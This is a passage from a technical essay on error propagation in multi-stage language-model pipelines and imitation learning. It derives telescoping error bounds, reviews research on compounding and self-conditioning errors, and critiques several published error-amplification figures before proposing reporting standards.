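Now imagine a series of hybrid pipelines. Hybrid $k$ uses the reference version of the first $k$ stages and the real version of the rest, so hybrid 0 is the real pipeline and hybrid $n$ is the reference. Hybrids $k-1$ and $k$ differ only in stage $k$, which moves their states apart by at most $\varepsilon_k$. All later stages are the same in both, so each of them multiplies the distance by at most its contraction coefficient. Adding up the steps from hybrid 0 to hybrid $n$ gives the telescoping bound:

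$$D_{TV}(P_n, P_n^*) \le \sum_{k=1}^{n} \varepsilon_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{n} \eta(K_j).$$

If every stage has the same error $\varepsilon$ and the same coefficient $\eta < 1$, the sum is $\varepsilon(1-\eta^n)/(1-\eta)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the sum stays below $0.05/0.15 \approx 0.333$ for any number of stages. The two-state model with $a = 0.05$ and $s = 0.9$ has the same limit, because the bound is exact for that model.

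Without contraction, the bound on total error after $n$ stages is $n\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.25 for 5 stages, 0.5 for 10 and 1 for 20, where it is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. A two-state pipeline that never recovers has an error rate of only 0.642 after 20 stages, because a new error in a run that is already wrong doesn't raise the error rate.

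Early errors have more chances to disappear. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline without checks, about 95% of the altered figures survived the Analyst, 71% the Writer and 92% the Reviewer. Suppose each of the four agents made a fresh error with probability 0.05, and these errors survived at the same rates. The Researcher would contribute 0.031 to the final error, the Analyst 0.033, the Writer 0.046 and the Reviewer 0.050. The total would be 0.16, compared with 0.20 if every error survived. This is an estimate rather than a bound because the survival rates are averages.

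### Pipelines that keep everything

The published versions of the bound for text generated token by token contain no contraction coefficients. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) show that the distance between two distributions of whole texts is at most the expected sum of the distances at each token, and they use this result to train models one token at a time. In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) prove the same inequality with hybrids like those above, as part of a method for forcing a model's output to match a pattern.

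The coefficients are missing because each one equals exactly 1. The state here is all of the text so far, and two different texts stay different whatever the model appends to them. The coefficients are also 1 in a pipeline that passes its full transcript along, so multiplying them stage by stage gains nothing there.

The reader of the final report sees only the last output, though. The hybrid argument also works if we treat everything after stage $k$ as one large stage that turns the state $S_k$ into the report. Its coefficient $\eta_{k \to n}$ is the largest distance between the distributions of reports for any two states after stage $k$, and the bound for the report becomes $\sum_k \varepsilon_k\, \eta_{k \to n}$. If no change to the note can shift the distribution of reports by more than 0.6, an extractor error of 0.05 contributes at most 0.03, even if the transcript keeps the wrong note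 for ever. (Only states that share the same filing matter, because the real and reference pipelines start from the same one.)

If the reference stage has only one right output, the bound doesn't even need the worst case. The real stage gives that output with probability $1 - \varepsilon_k$ and some wrong output otherwise. A team can therefore replace the coefficient with the distance between the reports that follow the stage's own wrong outputs and those that follow the right one. They can measure this distance by inserting the stage's real errors into runs that were right up to that point.

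### Mistakes that lead to untested inputs

Each $\varepsilon_k$ is an average over correct inputs, and so is the result of any test that feeds a stage correct notes and checks its answers. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how much such a test can miss in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert, such as a driver, from recordings. The usual theory of supervised learning assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Here the program's own actions determine what it sees next, so one mistake can take it to states that the expert never visited. Recordings of a good driver, for example, rarely show how to get back from the verge. This mismatch between training inputs and inputs in use is called distribution shift.

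Suppose the program errs at an average rate $e$ on the expert's states, a run has $T$ steps, and each wrong step costs 1. A first mistake at step $t$ can spoil that step and all the steps after it, $T - t + 1$ in total. If the rate is the same at every step, the expected cost is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\, e.$$

If the mistakes cluster at the start of the run, the total error can approach $T^2 e$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell with showing that growth of this order occurs in a system with only three states.

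Take $e = 0.01$ and $T = 20$, and assume that the program never recovers. Step $t$ is then wrong with probability $1 - 0.99^t$, and adding these probabilities gives 1.97 expected wrong steps. If errors were not inherited, the figure would be 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. With 40 steps the two numbers are 7.23 and 0.4, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the cost in the first case and only doubles it in the second. (The general bound $T^2 e$ is 4 for 20 steps and 16 for 40.)

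The bound contains a square because it counts every wrong step. The chance that step $t$ is wrong is at most $te$, which is the telescoping bound without contraction, and summing this over all the steps gives quadratic growth. The last step in the example is wrong with probability 0.18, below the linear bound of 0.2. A team that cares only about the final report should therefore use the linear bound. The quadratic bound suits a pipeline in which each stage has consequences of its own, such as placing an order or writing to a client.

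In the two-state model, recovery reduces the number of wrong steps in 20 from 1.97 to 1.15 when the survival probability is 0.9, and to 0.37 when it is 0.5. In both cases the number of wrong steps eventually grows in proportion to $T$, because each mistake affects only a limited stretch of the run.

Another remedy is to measure errors on the states that the learner itself reaches. The DAgger algorithm, as Foster and colleagues describe it, lets the learner act and asks the expert for the right action at every step. The guarantee depends on a recoverability parameter $\mu$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $\mu$ does not grow with $T$, the total loss grows only linearly in $T$. The telescoping bound has a matching form that averages each stage's error over the inputs it actually receives and uses the contraction coefficients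 of the reference stages.

This helps only if a flawless reference stage would correct the mistake. An analyst who sees only a note with revenue of 120 should report 20% growth, and a flawless writer should pass that on. In such a pipeline, testing stages on real inputs would still help find stages that handle unusual notes badly, but it wouldn't improve the bound, because the reference stages don't correct anything.

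### Learning from complete runs

The bound $T^2 e$ takes the error rate $e$ as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how much a learner loses after training on $N$ recorded runs. The learner chooses a policy, a rule for picking the next action, from a set $\Pi$ of candidates. The older analysis, which measures training error by the number of wrong predictions, gives a loss of order $T^2 \ln\lvert\Pi\rvert / N$ if every step contributes to the loss.

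Language models normally train with the logarithmic loss, which is lowest for the candidate that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so minimising this loss step by step also fits the distribution of complete runs. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, this limits the share of runs containing any mistake to order $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert / N$, whatever their length. A run with a mistake can add at most $T$ to the total error, so the bound has one fewer factor of $T$. If the whole run receives a single score between 0 and $R$, the bound does not depend on $T$.

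The improvement depends on the steps sharing parameters, so that one policy is chosen for the whole run. The table gives Foster and colleagues' bounds for such experts, omitting constant factors. In the right-hand column, $m$ is the number of candidates for each step.

| What counts | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the run, up to $R$ | $R \ln\lvert\Pi\rvert / N$ | $T R \ln m / N$ |
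| Every step, up to 1 each | $T \ln\lvert\Pi\rvert / N$ | $T^2 \ln m / N$ |

The right-hand column has an extra factor of $T$ because a separate policy is chosen for each step, so the numbers of choices multiply. Twenty steps with 1,000 candidates each allow $1{,}000^{20}$ combinations, whose logarithm is twenty times the logarithm of 1,000. With 10,000 recorded runs, the bottom row gives about 0.014 wrong steps for a shared policy and 0.28 for separate ones.

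The set $\Pi$ must also contain the expert's own policy, which makes the problem well-specified. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of $T$ when every step counts, although a condition similar to recoverability makes the growth linear again. "Horizon-free" means only that $T$ does not appear explicitly, since longer tasks may need a larger $\Pi$.

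In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the loss, scaled for the length of the run, did not get worse as runs became longer. The results for language generation were largely similar, but less clear-cut.

### When no candidate fits

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the case where $\Pi$ does not contain the expert's policy. They measure error over complete texts by a squared Hellinger distance, $D_H^2 = \sum_s (\sqrt{P(s)} - \sqrt{Q(s)})^2$. (This is twice the square of the Hellinger distance used earlier for the writer's reports.) If a user scores each text from 0 to 1, the learned model's average score is at most $D_H$ below the expert's.

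In the well-specified case, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2 \ln(\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)}{N}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 recorded texts and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.002, so the average score falls by at most 0.045, whether the texts are 20 or 2,000 tokens long.

In the misspecified case, even the best candidate is at a squared distance $D_H^2 = \epsilon^2 > 0$ from the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues construct examples in which minimizing the logarithmic loss selects a candidate whose squared distance is of order $\epsilon^2 T$. If $\epsilon^2 = 0.002$ and we ignore constant factors, this squared distance is 0.04 for $T = 20$ tokens and 1 for $T = 500$. More training data would not help, because this candidate has the lowest logarithmic loss on the recordings.

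They also found that a better training method could avoid this in principle. A different estimator keeps the ratio of the learned model's squared distance to the best candidate's below a constant, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical at scale. For any method that minimises a sum of per-token losses, the ratio grows at least in proportion to $T$ in the worst case. For a simple class of linear models with two possible tokens, efficient algorithms can divide that growth by any chosen constant, with more computation. Under misspecification, the usual way of training models that write one token after another can therefore produce amplification with length, though such amplification is not inevitable for these models.

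### Exponential growth

All of these bounds assume that the learner can match the expert exactly most of the time. With continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, it almost never will. If each action is counted as right or wrong, the error rate $e$ is then 1 at every step, and the bound $T^2 e$ is useless. The measurement therefore has to include the size of the error, and the gain can then exceed 1.

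The telescoping argument carries over to the Wasserstein distance. If stage $k$ adds an error of average size $\delta_k$ on correct inputs, and $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of stage $j$, then

$$W_n \le \sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{n} L_j.$$

For $\delta_k = 0.05$ at every stage, the bound grows as follows.

| Stages | $L = 0.85$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
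| 10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 9.33 |

Showing that error can grow quickly requires a lower bound, because an upper bound may be loose. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove a lower bound for control systems. They construct problems in which any learner restricted to simple policies makes errors in use that exceed the best achievable error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in $T$. A simple policy here is a smooth function of the current state, plus at most some noise that does not depend on the state.

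The systems in these problems are stable both without control and under the expert's control, so the effect of a disturbance dies out quickly. But the learner does not know the system's dynamics. The recordings fit two different systems, each with its own expert, and each expert's policy would destabilise the other's system. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert. If the learner imitates the expert well on the recorded states, it destabilises at least one of the two systems, and small errors then grow exponentially.

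The result need not hold for policies that are not smooth, use more than the current state, or add noise that depends strongly on the state. In simulations on one of these systems, a method that commits to several actions at a time accumulated much less error than ordinary imitation. Ordinary imitation also works if the expert's recordings cover the possible states widely enough. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

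### From one model to a chain of calls

A language-model pipeline passes discrete text, so each stage's error can be measured in total variation. The probability of a wrong final report is then at most the sum of the stage errors, so it cannot grow exponentially with the number of stages. The size of a numerical error can still grow, as when a 9% error in revenue becomes a 100% error in the revenue growth rate. It would grow exponentially only if stage after stage amplified it by a comparable factor, which is more plausible in a loop that keeps adjusting the same quantity than in a sequence of extractor, analyst and writer.

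The telescoping bound holds however the stages are built. It also links the two meanings of horizon, the number of tokens and the number of calls. Under the inequality of Ji and colleagues, a call that writes 500 tokens with an average distance of 0.0001 per token has a stage error of at most 0.05. Splitting one long call into several shorter ones does not change the sum of the per-token distances unless it changes the average distance per token.

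The horizon-free result carries over much less easily because it concerns one policy that learns from complete, correct runs. A typical team writes a separate prompt for each stage and tunes it on that stage's own examples, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the table above. Using the same underlying model at every stage does not change this if the prompts are chosen separately. A team that fine-tuned a single model on full transcripts of correct runs would come closer to the theorem's conditions.

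Pipelines are also easily misspecified by design. Rohatgi and colleagues mention the case in which the right action depends on the whole history but the learner sees only the current state. Singh and Pawar's Writer has this problem because it reads the Analyst's text and not the filing. The remedy is to let the Writer read the filing, since better prompts or more examples can't fix this.

Replacing one stage of a chain can cause distribution shift in the stages after it, a problem that a single model doesn't have. For example, a new extractor might make fewer errors but write its notes in a style unfamiliar to the analyst. Yoon and Kim describe the same problem when they suspect that later stages adapt to the usual errors of earlier ones. After any replacement, a team therefore needs to measure the stage errors again, including those of the unchanged stages.

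### Errors in a model's own history

Stage errors could also rise during a run because earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

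The main measure of performance, turn accuracy, is the share of turns in which the model updates its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right, so it excludes errors inherited from earlier turns. In the basic test, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families (4 to 32 billion parameters) received one word per turn and had to answer without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Turn accuracy then fell as the conversation went on.

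To separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then compared accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect they call self-conditioning. Hard examples can't explain this second effect because the experimenters set the history themselves.

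Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no less affected by errors in their history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because models are trained to produce plausible continuations of their context, they follow a history full of errors with more errors.

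By contrast, Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before answering, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The system removed their earlier reasoning from the history, and their new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. This is a little puzzling, because a running total requires either the last answer or a fresh addition of all the numbers. A model that added everything again would also avoid inherited errors, but its correct total would count as a mistake under the definition of turn accuracy whenever the previous total was wrong.

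Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still got worse when artificial histories contained faulty steps. Asking models to check their previous total at each turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks soon filled up the context. The thinking Qwen3 models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing Gemma3 12B only the most recent turns worked considerably better. Earlier turns can be dropped in this task because the last total contains everything the next turn needs.

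Self-conditioning does not explain all the errors in these experiments, because it can't cause the first mistake in a run. Qwen3-32B, the strongest of the smaller models, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Its chance of a first mistake must therefore have averaged at least 4.5% per turn, despite near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. Sinha and colleagues also tested looking up numbers and adding them as separate tasks, and models did both almost perfectly over many turns. Keeping a running total was harder, and combining it with the lookups was harder still. A team that tests each operation separately could therefore badly underestimate the stage error.

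By the same reasoning, self-conditioning raises the number of errors after the first, as in Ross and Bagnell's argument. The chance that a run contains at least one error doesn't rise and stays below $n\varepsilon$. In an invented example, the chance of a fresh error at each step is 0.01 plus $c$ times the share of earlier steps with a fresh error. Over 100 steps, the expected number of fresh errors is 1.0 for $c = 0$, 1.9 for $c = 0.5$ and 4.1 for $c = 0.9$. In the long run the error rate approaches $0.01/(1-c)$, so the total again grows in proportion to the number of steps, but ten times as fast for $c = 0.9$ as for $c = 0$.

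Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs, looking for notes about agents that repeated earlier mistakes. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning, but acknowledge that judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it still lacks the same information.

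*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from injected histories without an environment, where the record of an action can't be separated from its consequences. It extends the experiment by varying the two independently, and finds that removing an error from the history hurts when the error remains in the environment. If an agent books the wrong flight and someone deletes the booking from its history, the booking still exists, but the agent no longer has any reason to cancel it. A pipeline runs the same risk if it cleans its transcript after a stage has already written to a database.

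A history with mistakes may even help if it also shows how the agent corrected them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had already recovered from one error by themselves recovered from 56.8% of later errors. The rate was 76.0% for errors of the same type as the first and 47.5% for errors of a different type. Part of this gap may arise because a type of error that an agent has already fixed once is probably easier to fix. But a survival probability of 1 is clearly too pessimistic for these agents.

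Most stages in a pipeline start with a fresh context and never see their own earlier answers, which protects them from self-conditioning in the strict sense. They do see other stages' mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues did not test whether those have the same effect. If every stage receives the whole transcript, a team can test for this effect by putting errors into earlier outputs that the current stage does not need. If the stage's own error rate rises, those outputs should stay out of its context.

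## Checking a published amplification figure

Readers usually can't rerun the experiment behind a published error amplification factor, but they can still work out what the factor means by asking six questions.

1. What did the experimenters divide by what? Write down the numerator and the denominator with their values. If both are error rates, the ratio can't exceed one divided by the denominator. A system that fails on half of all tasks to begin with can get worse by a factor of 2 at most.
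2. Which runs did they compare? Measuring propagation requires a second run on the same task that lacks only the corruption. Comparing two different systems, or the first and last stage of one run, answers a different question.
3. Which distance or score did they use? Check that it means the same at both points and that a flawless output gets zero.
4. How large would the figure be if nothing had gone wrong? The answer depends on the noise floor of the later stage.
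5. How did they average? Small denominators can inflate a mean of ratios, and thousands of pairs of runs may come from a few dozen tasks.
6. Did they separate fresh errors from inherited ones? If not, a high figure may only mean that the later stages make many mistakes of their own.

### The 17.2-fold figure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent arrangement, three agents work without seeing each other's messages, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator assigns tasks to three agents and checks their results. The decentralised agents debate with each other, and the hybrid arrangement adds some debate to an orchestrator. The introduction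 states that independent systems amplify errors 17.2-fold, because "individual mistakes cascade to the final output", and centralised systems 4.4-fold.

The published amplification figure cannot be a ratio of error rates, although it sounds like one. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no system could fail more than 1/0.534 = 1.87 times as often. The third column below is calculated from the published success rates.

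| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate relative to single agent | Published factor | Turns relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 6.2 |

A 2026 revision of the paper distinguishes a task-level factor from a trace-level factor. The task-level factor is the ratio of failure rates, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 and the 4.4 are trace-level factors, meant to measure how much extra computation coordination failures between agents cause, as estimated from the tokens in the logs. The main text describes this measure in words but gives no formula, so a reader can't identify the numerator and the denominator.

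The description also fits the other results poorly. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the paper lists their coordination failure rate as 0%, yet they have the largest factor, 17.2. That figure also can't be a multiple of the total work, since independent systems took only 1.6 times as many turns as the single agent.

A third measure in the same paper counts factual errors. Independent systems made 4.6% more of them than the single agent, while the other three arrangements, in which agents check each other's work, made 22.7% fewer on average. Independent systems therefore multiply errors by 17.2 on the trace-level measure, 1.18 on the failure rate and 1.05 on factual errors. Centralised systems amplify errors on the trace-level measure, make almost no difference to the failure rate, and belong to the group that makes fewer factual errors on average.

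None of these measures traces an error from one stage to the next. The experimenters inserted no errors, the comparison is with a different system, and the figures do not separate new errors from inherited ones. The independent arrangement also allows little propagation, because its only handoff is to the aggregator. One agent's mistake can reach the final output but can't mislead another agent.

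Kim and colleagues also apply a single constant factor for each arrangement to all six benchmarks, but the effect of working independently varied a lot between tasks. The independent system failed about 0.7 times as often as the single agent on Finance Agent, a set of questions for financial analysts, and 1.9 times as often on PlanCraft, which involves crafting objects in Minecraft. The factor's 95% interval, 14.3 to 20.1, does not reflect these differences.

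Kim and colleagues also tested whether the trace-level factor helps predict success. It had no significant effect once they included other measures of coordination (p = 0.658), and they conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between arrangements better than error propagation does. The regression is weak evidence for this conclusion too, because it contains five coordination measures, each with one value per arrangement according to the paper, and five arrangements can separate the effects of at most four such measures.

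The figure has already appeared in a context where it doesn't belong. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a theorem that defines amplification as a system's failure probability divided by a single agent's. Without any checks, the system's failure probability is the chance of at least one fresh error among $n$ agents that each err with probability $p$, so the ratio is

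$$\frac{1 - (1-p)^n}{p} \le n.$$

Kim and colleagues used three agents, so the ratio could be at most 3. A ratio of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents.

Treating the numbers as failure ratios would also misrepresent the orchestrator. The factor for independent systems is 3.9 times the factor for centralised ones. If errors are rare, the theorem's assumptions would then imply that the orchestrator catches about 74% of them. But Kim and colleagues counted 24% fewer numerical errors, 36% fewer contradictions and 67% fewer omissions of context in centralised systems than in the baseline.

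### A score that falls along the chain

*Hallucination Cascade* reports an amplification factor below one. In its experiments, agents write in turn about a topic such as vaccines or black holes, and each agent reads the original prompt and all earlier answers. In 250 runs with three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Dividing the last score by the first gives the published factor of 0.644. In 250 runs with two agents, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.837. Because these are ratios of averages, small denominators are not a problem.

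To compute the score, a program first splits each answer into short factual claims. It then compares each claim with verified reference facts and with known patterns of hallucination:

$$r = \frac{(1 - s) + \lambda \psi}{1 + \lambda}.$$

Here $s$ is the claim's similarity to the closest reference fact, $\psi$ is its resemblance to the closest pattern, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the patterns. A language model also classifies the claim as correct, unsupported, fabricated, contradictory or inconsistent with its context, which gives a second number, $q$. The answer's score is a weighted average of the mean $r$ and the mean $q$ over all its claims. The better the claims match the reference facts, the more weight $r$ gets.

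This formula gives even a flawless claim a nonzero score. The resemblance $\psi$ is 0.5 when a claim's embedding is unrelated to that of the closest pattern, so such a claim would have $r = 0.25$ if it were identical to a reference fact and $\lambda = 1$. If every answer's score included a fixed 0.2 from this effect, the part that reflects actual hallucination would have fallen from 0.222 to 0.072, a factor of 0.32 instead of 0.644.

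The score also depends on how the scorer works. Without the step that splits answers into claims, the final score rose from 0.272 to 0.338, and without the comparison with reference facts, it rose to 0.301. The paper interprets these increases as additional hallucination. But in its algorithm, both components only score the answers and don't help write them, so the increases may come from the change in scorer alone.

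There is no reference run, and the first and last answers come from different models. In the published averages, GPT-5.3 scores 0.417564 over all its answers, the same as the average for first answers, and LLaMA-3-70B scores 0.272413, the same as the average for last answers in chains of three. GPT-5.3 therefore always wrote first, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and, in the longer chains, LLaMA. The factor of 0.644 compares an answer that LLaMA wrote after reading two others with an answer that GPT-5.3 wrote from the prompt alone.

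A further experiment used all six orders of the three models, which allows a better comparison. For each model, the table gives the results for the two orders that end with it.

| Last model | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

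GPT-5.3's answers scored 0.418 on average when it wrote first and 0.332 when it wrote last. The factor for the same model is therefore about 0.8, and the rest of the published drop probably comes from switching to LLaMA. This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't give the number of runs for each order. The order used in the main experiment scored 0.272 in that experiment and 0.263 in this comparison, so differences of about 0.01 may be noise.

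The switch may also explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the chains of three. The paper attributes the fall to revision, which it says removes valid details along with errors, but GPT-5.3's accuracy was about 0.79 whether it wrote first or last. Whether errors appear to amplify also depends on the choice of score. If error is defined as one minus accuracy, it grew from 0.211 to 0.231, so the same runs show amplification by a factor of about 1.1.

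The average score can fall without any corrections. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, 8 of them false, and each true claim scores 0 and each false claim scores 1. The average is 0.40. The next agent could reduce it to 0.25 in any of three ways.

| What the next agent does | False claims | All claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 3 false claims | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Deletes 4 false claims | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
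| Adds 12 true claims | 8 | 32 | 0.25 |

The ratio of last to first score is 0.625 in each case, although all the original errors remain in the third case. An experimenter has to follow individual claims to tell these cases apart. *Hallucination Cascade* does this by matching each claim with the most similar one in the next answer. It counts 35.2% of claims as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as preserved hallucinations, 7.3% as amplified and 11.4% as deleted. Another 3.8% were true claims that the next agent distorted or needlessly removed, and 1.6% changed their meaning. On these figures, correction was about three times as common as deletion.

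However, the share of corrected claims may include some regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose 30% of claims are false and the scorer misjudges 20% of all claims at random. It will flag 38% of the claims as false, and about 63% of those will really be false. If the next agent copies the text word for word and the scorer judges it afresh, 42% of the flagged claims will pass and look corrected, even though the text hasn't changed.

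Regression to the mean can't explain the fall in the average over all runs, because the scorer would still flag 38% of all claims in the copied text. It does affect any analysis that starts from claims or runs with high scores. An experimenter can measure the effect by scoring the same text twice, the second time with the context that the next agent would have supplied. The share of claims that appear corrected is the noise floor for the count of corrected claims.

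Inserting false claims into some first answers and leaving others unchanged would supply the missing reference run. *Hallucination Cascade* lists such an injection experiment among its configurations but reports no results from it.

### Errors inserted late in a chain of reasoning

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) inserted errors and reported the results in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*. They had Qwen2.5-7B solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection step by step. They took solutions already checked as correct, altered one step and let the model continue from there. A numeric error changes a number slightly, and a symbolic error replaces an operation with its inverse, such as plus with minus.

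| Type of error | Steps in solution | Altered step | Accuracy after the change | Published fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 4 | 2 | 81.11% | 14.64 |
| Numeric | 4 | 3 | 66.19% | 29.56 |
| Numeric | 4 | 4 | 44.06% | 51.69 |
| Symbolic | 2 | 2 | 54.88% | 43.97 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 2 | 78.28% | 17.91 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 3 | 39.41% | 56.78 |

Zhang and colleagues call the pattern late-stage fragility. They think the model gradually commits to a line of reasoning and loses the ability to correct it. They present this as a refinement of the common belief that early errors do the most damage.

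A simpler explanation is that late errors leave less room for correction. After an error in step 2 of four, the model can still recover in step 3, in step 4, or when it states the answer. After an error in step 4, it can recover only when it states the answer. If an error survives each chance with the same probability, 0.57, the final answer would be wrong in 19% of cases after an error in step 2, 32% after one in step 3 and 57% after one in step 4. The observed shares are 19%, 34% and 56%. The numeric results therefore fit a model whose ability to correct itself stays constant, although three numbers are not a very demanding test.

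The symbolic results show the effect of an additional step more directly. An error in step 2 lowered accuracy by 43.97 points when step 2 was the last step and by 17.91 points when another step followed, a difference of about 26 points.

An error's position may still matter somewhat. Errors in the last step did about 13 points more damage in three-step solutions than in two-step ones. This could reflect growing commitment, but the longer problems may also be harder. Without any inserted error, the model solved 96.19% of the three-step problems and 98.85% of the two-step ones.

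The reference values also need correcting. Zhang and colleagues measure each drop in accuracy from the model's accuracy on all problems of the same length, which is 95.75% for four-step problems. But they inserted errors only into correct solutions, where the model would presumably have reached the right answer almost every time without the error. The true drops are therefore probably 1 to 4 percentage points larger than the published ones. A proper reference run would have let the model continue from the same step without an error.

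The paper's appendix contradicts the table, which is a more serious problem. The appendix gives falls of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points for numeric errors at steps 2, 3 and 4, and describes them as relatively uniform. By these figures, there is almost no late-stage fragility and no benefit from additional steps. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so neither interpretation is secure until someone repeats the experiment.

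Even a successful repetition would be weak evidence about pipelines. The experiment covers a single chain of reasoning in one older model with 7 billion parameters. That model can read the problem throughout, whereas an agent that sees only its predecessor's text often has nothing to check it against. The tested model may also have memorized some answers, since the experiment uses 7,473 problems, the same number as GSM8K's public training set. The table also has no results for errors in step 1, where a misreading of the problem would do most of its harm.

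The advice to check late steps carefully may still be sound. Zhang and colleagues built a correction method, ASCoT, that applies stricter checks to later steps. Its accuracy on GSM8K with LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 86.9% to 84.3% when they weighted all steps equally. Both explanations predict this benefit, because under both a late error is less likely to disappear on its own.

### What to report

The table lists what each of the published figures measures and what remains unknown.

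| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 17.2 for independent and 4.4 for centralised systems, from Kim and colleagues | Extra work attributed to coordination failures, relative to a single agent | The formula, and how far any particular error travels |
| 0.644, from *Hallucination Cascade* | Average score of LLaMA's last answers divided by that of GPT-5.3's first answers | How much of the fall comes from correction, deletion, added claims or the change of model |
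| 51.69 and 14.64 points, from Zhang and colleagues | Loss of accuracy after a wrong number in the last or the second of four steps | Whether the model corrects late errors less readily, and which of the paper's two sets of results is right |

Anyone who publishes an amplification figure should report at least the following.

- The corruption, its size, how the experimenters produced it and the stage at which it enters.
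- The reference run, the number of runs in each condition, and whether paired runs share a random seed.
- The model and prompt at each stage, and everything that the stage can read.
- The distance or score at both points, with the numerator and denominator as well as their ratio.
- The noise floor at the later stage, measured with the value at the corrupted stage held fixed.
- The method of averaging, the number of separate tasks, and an interval obtained by resampling whole tasks.
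- The later stage's error rate after a correct input and after a wrong one.
- How many errors the later stages corrected, and how many disappeared because the text no longer mentioned the subject.

A short paragraph can report most of this for the writer in the financial pipeline, as in this example with invented numbers. On 200 filings, the experimenters replaced the analyst's correct growth figure with one that was 10 percentage points too high, and ran the writer, which could also read the filing, ten times with each version. The Wasserstein distance between the growth figures reported with the two versions averaged 6 points, compared with about 1 point between two sets of runs that both used the correct figure. The gain was 0.6, with a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.64 from resampling filings. Every report stated a growth figure, which was wrong in 10% of runs after a correct input and 70%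 after a wrong one.
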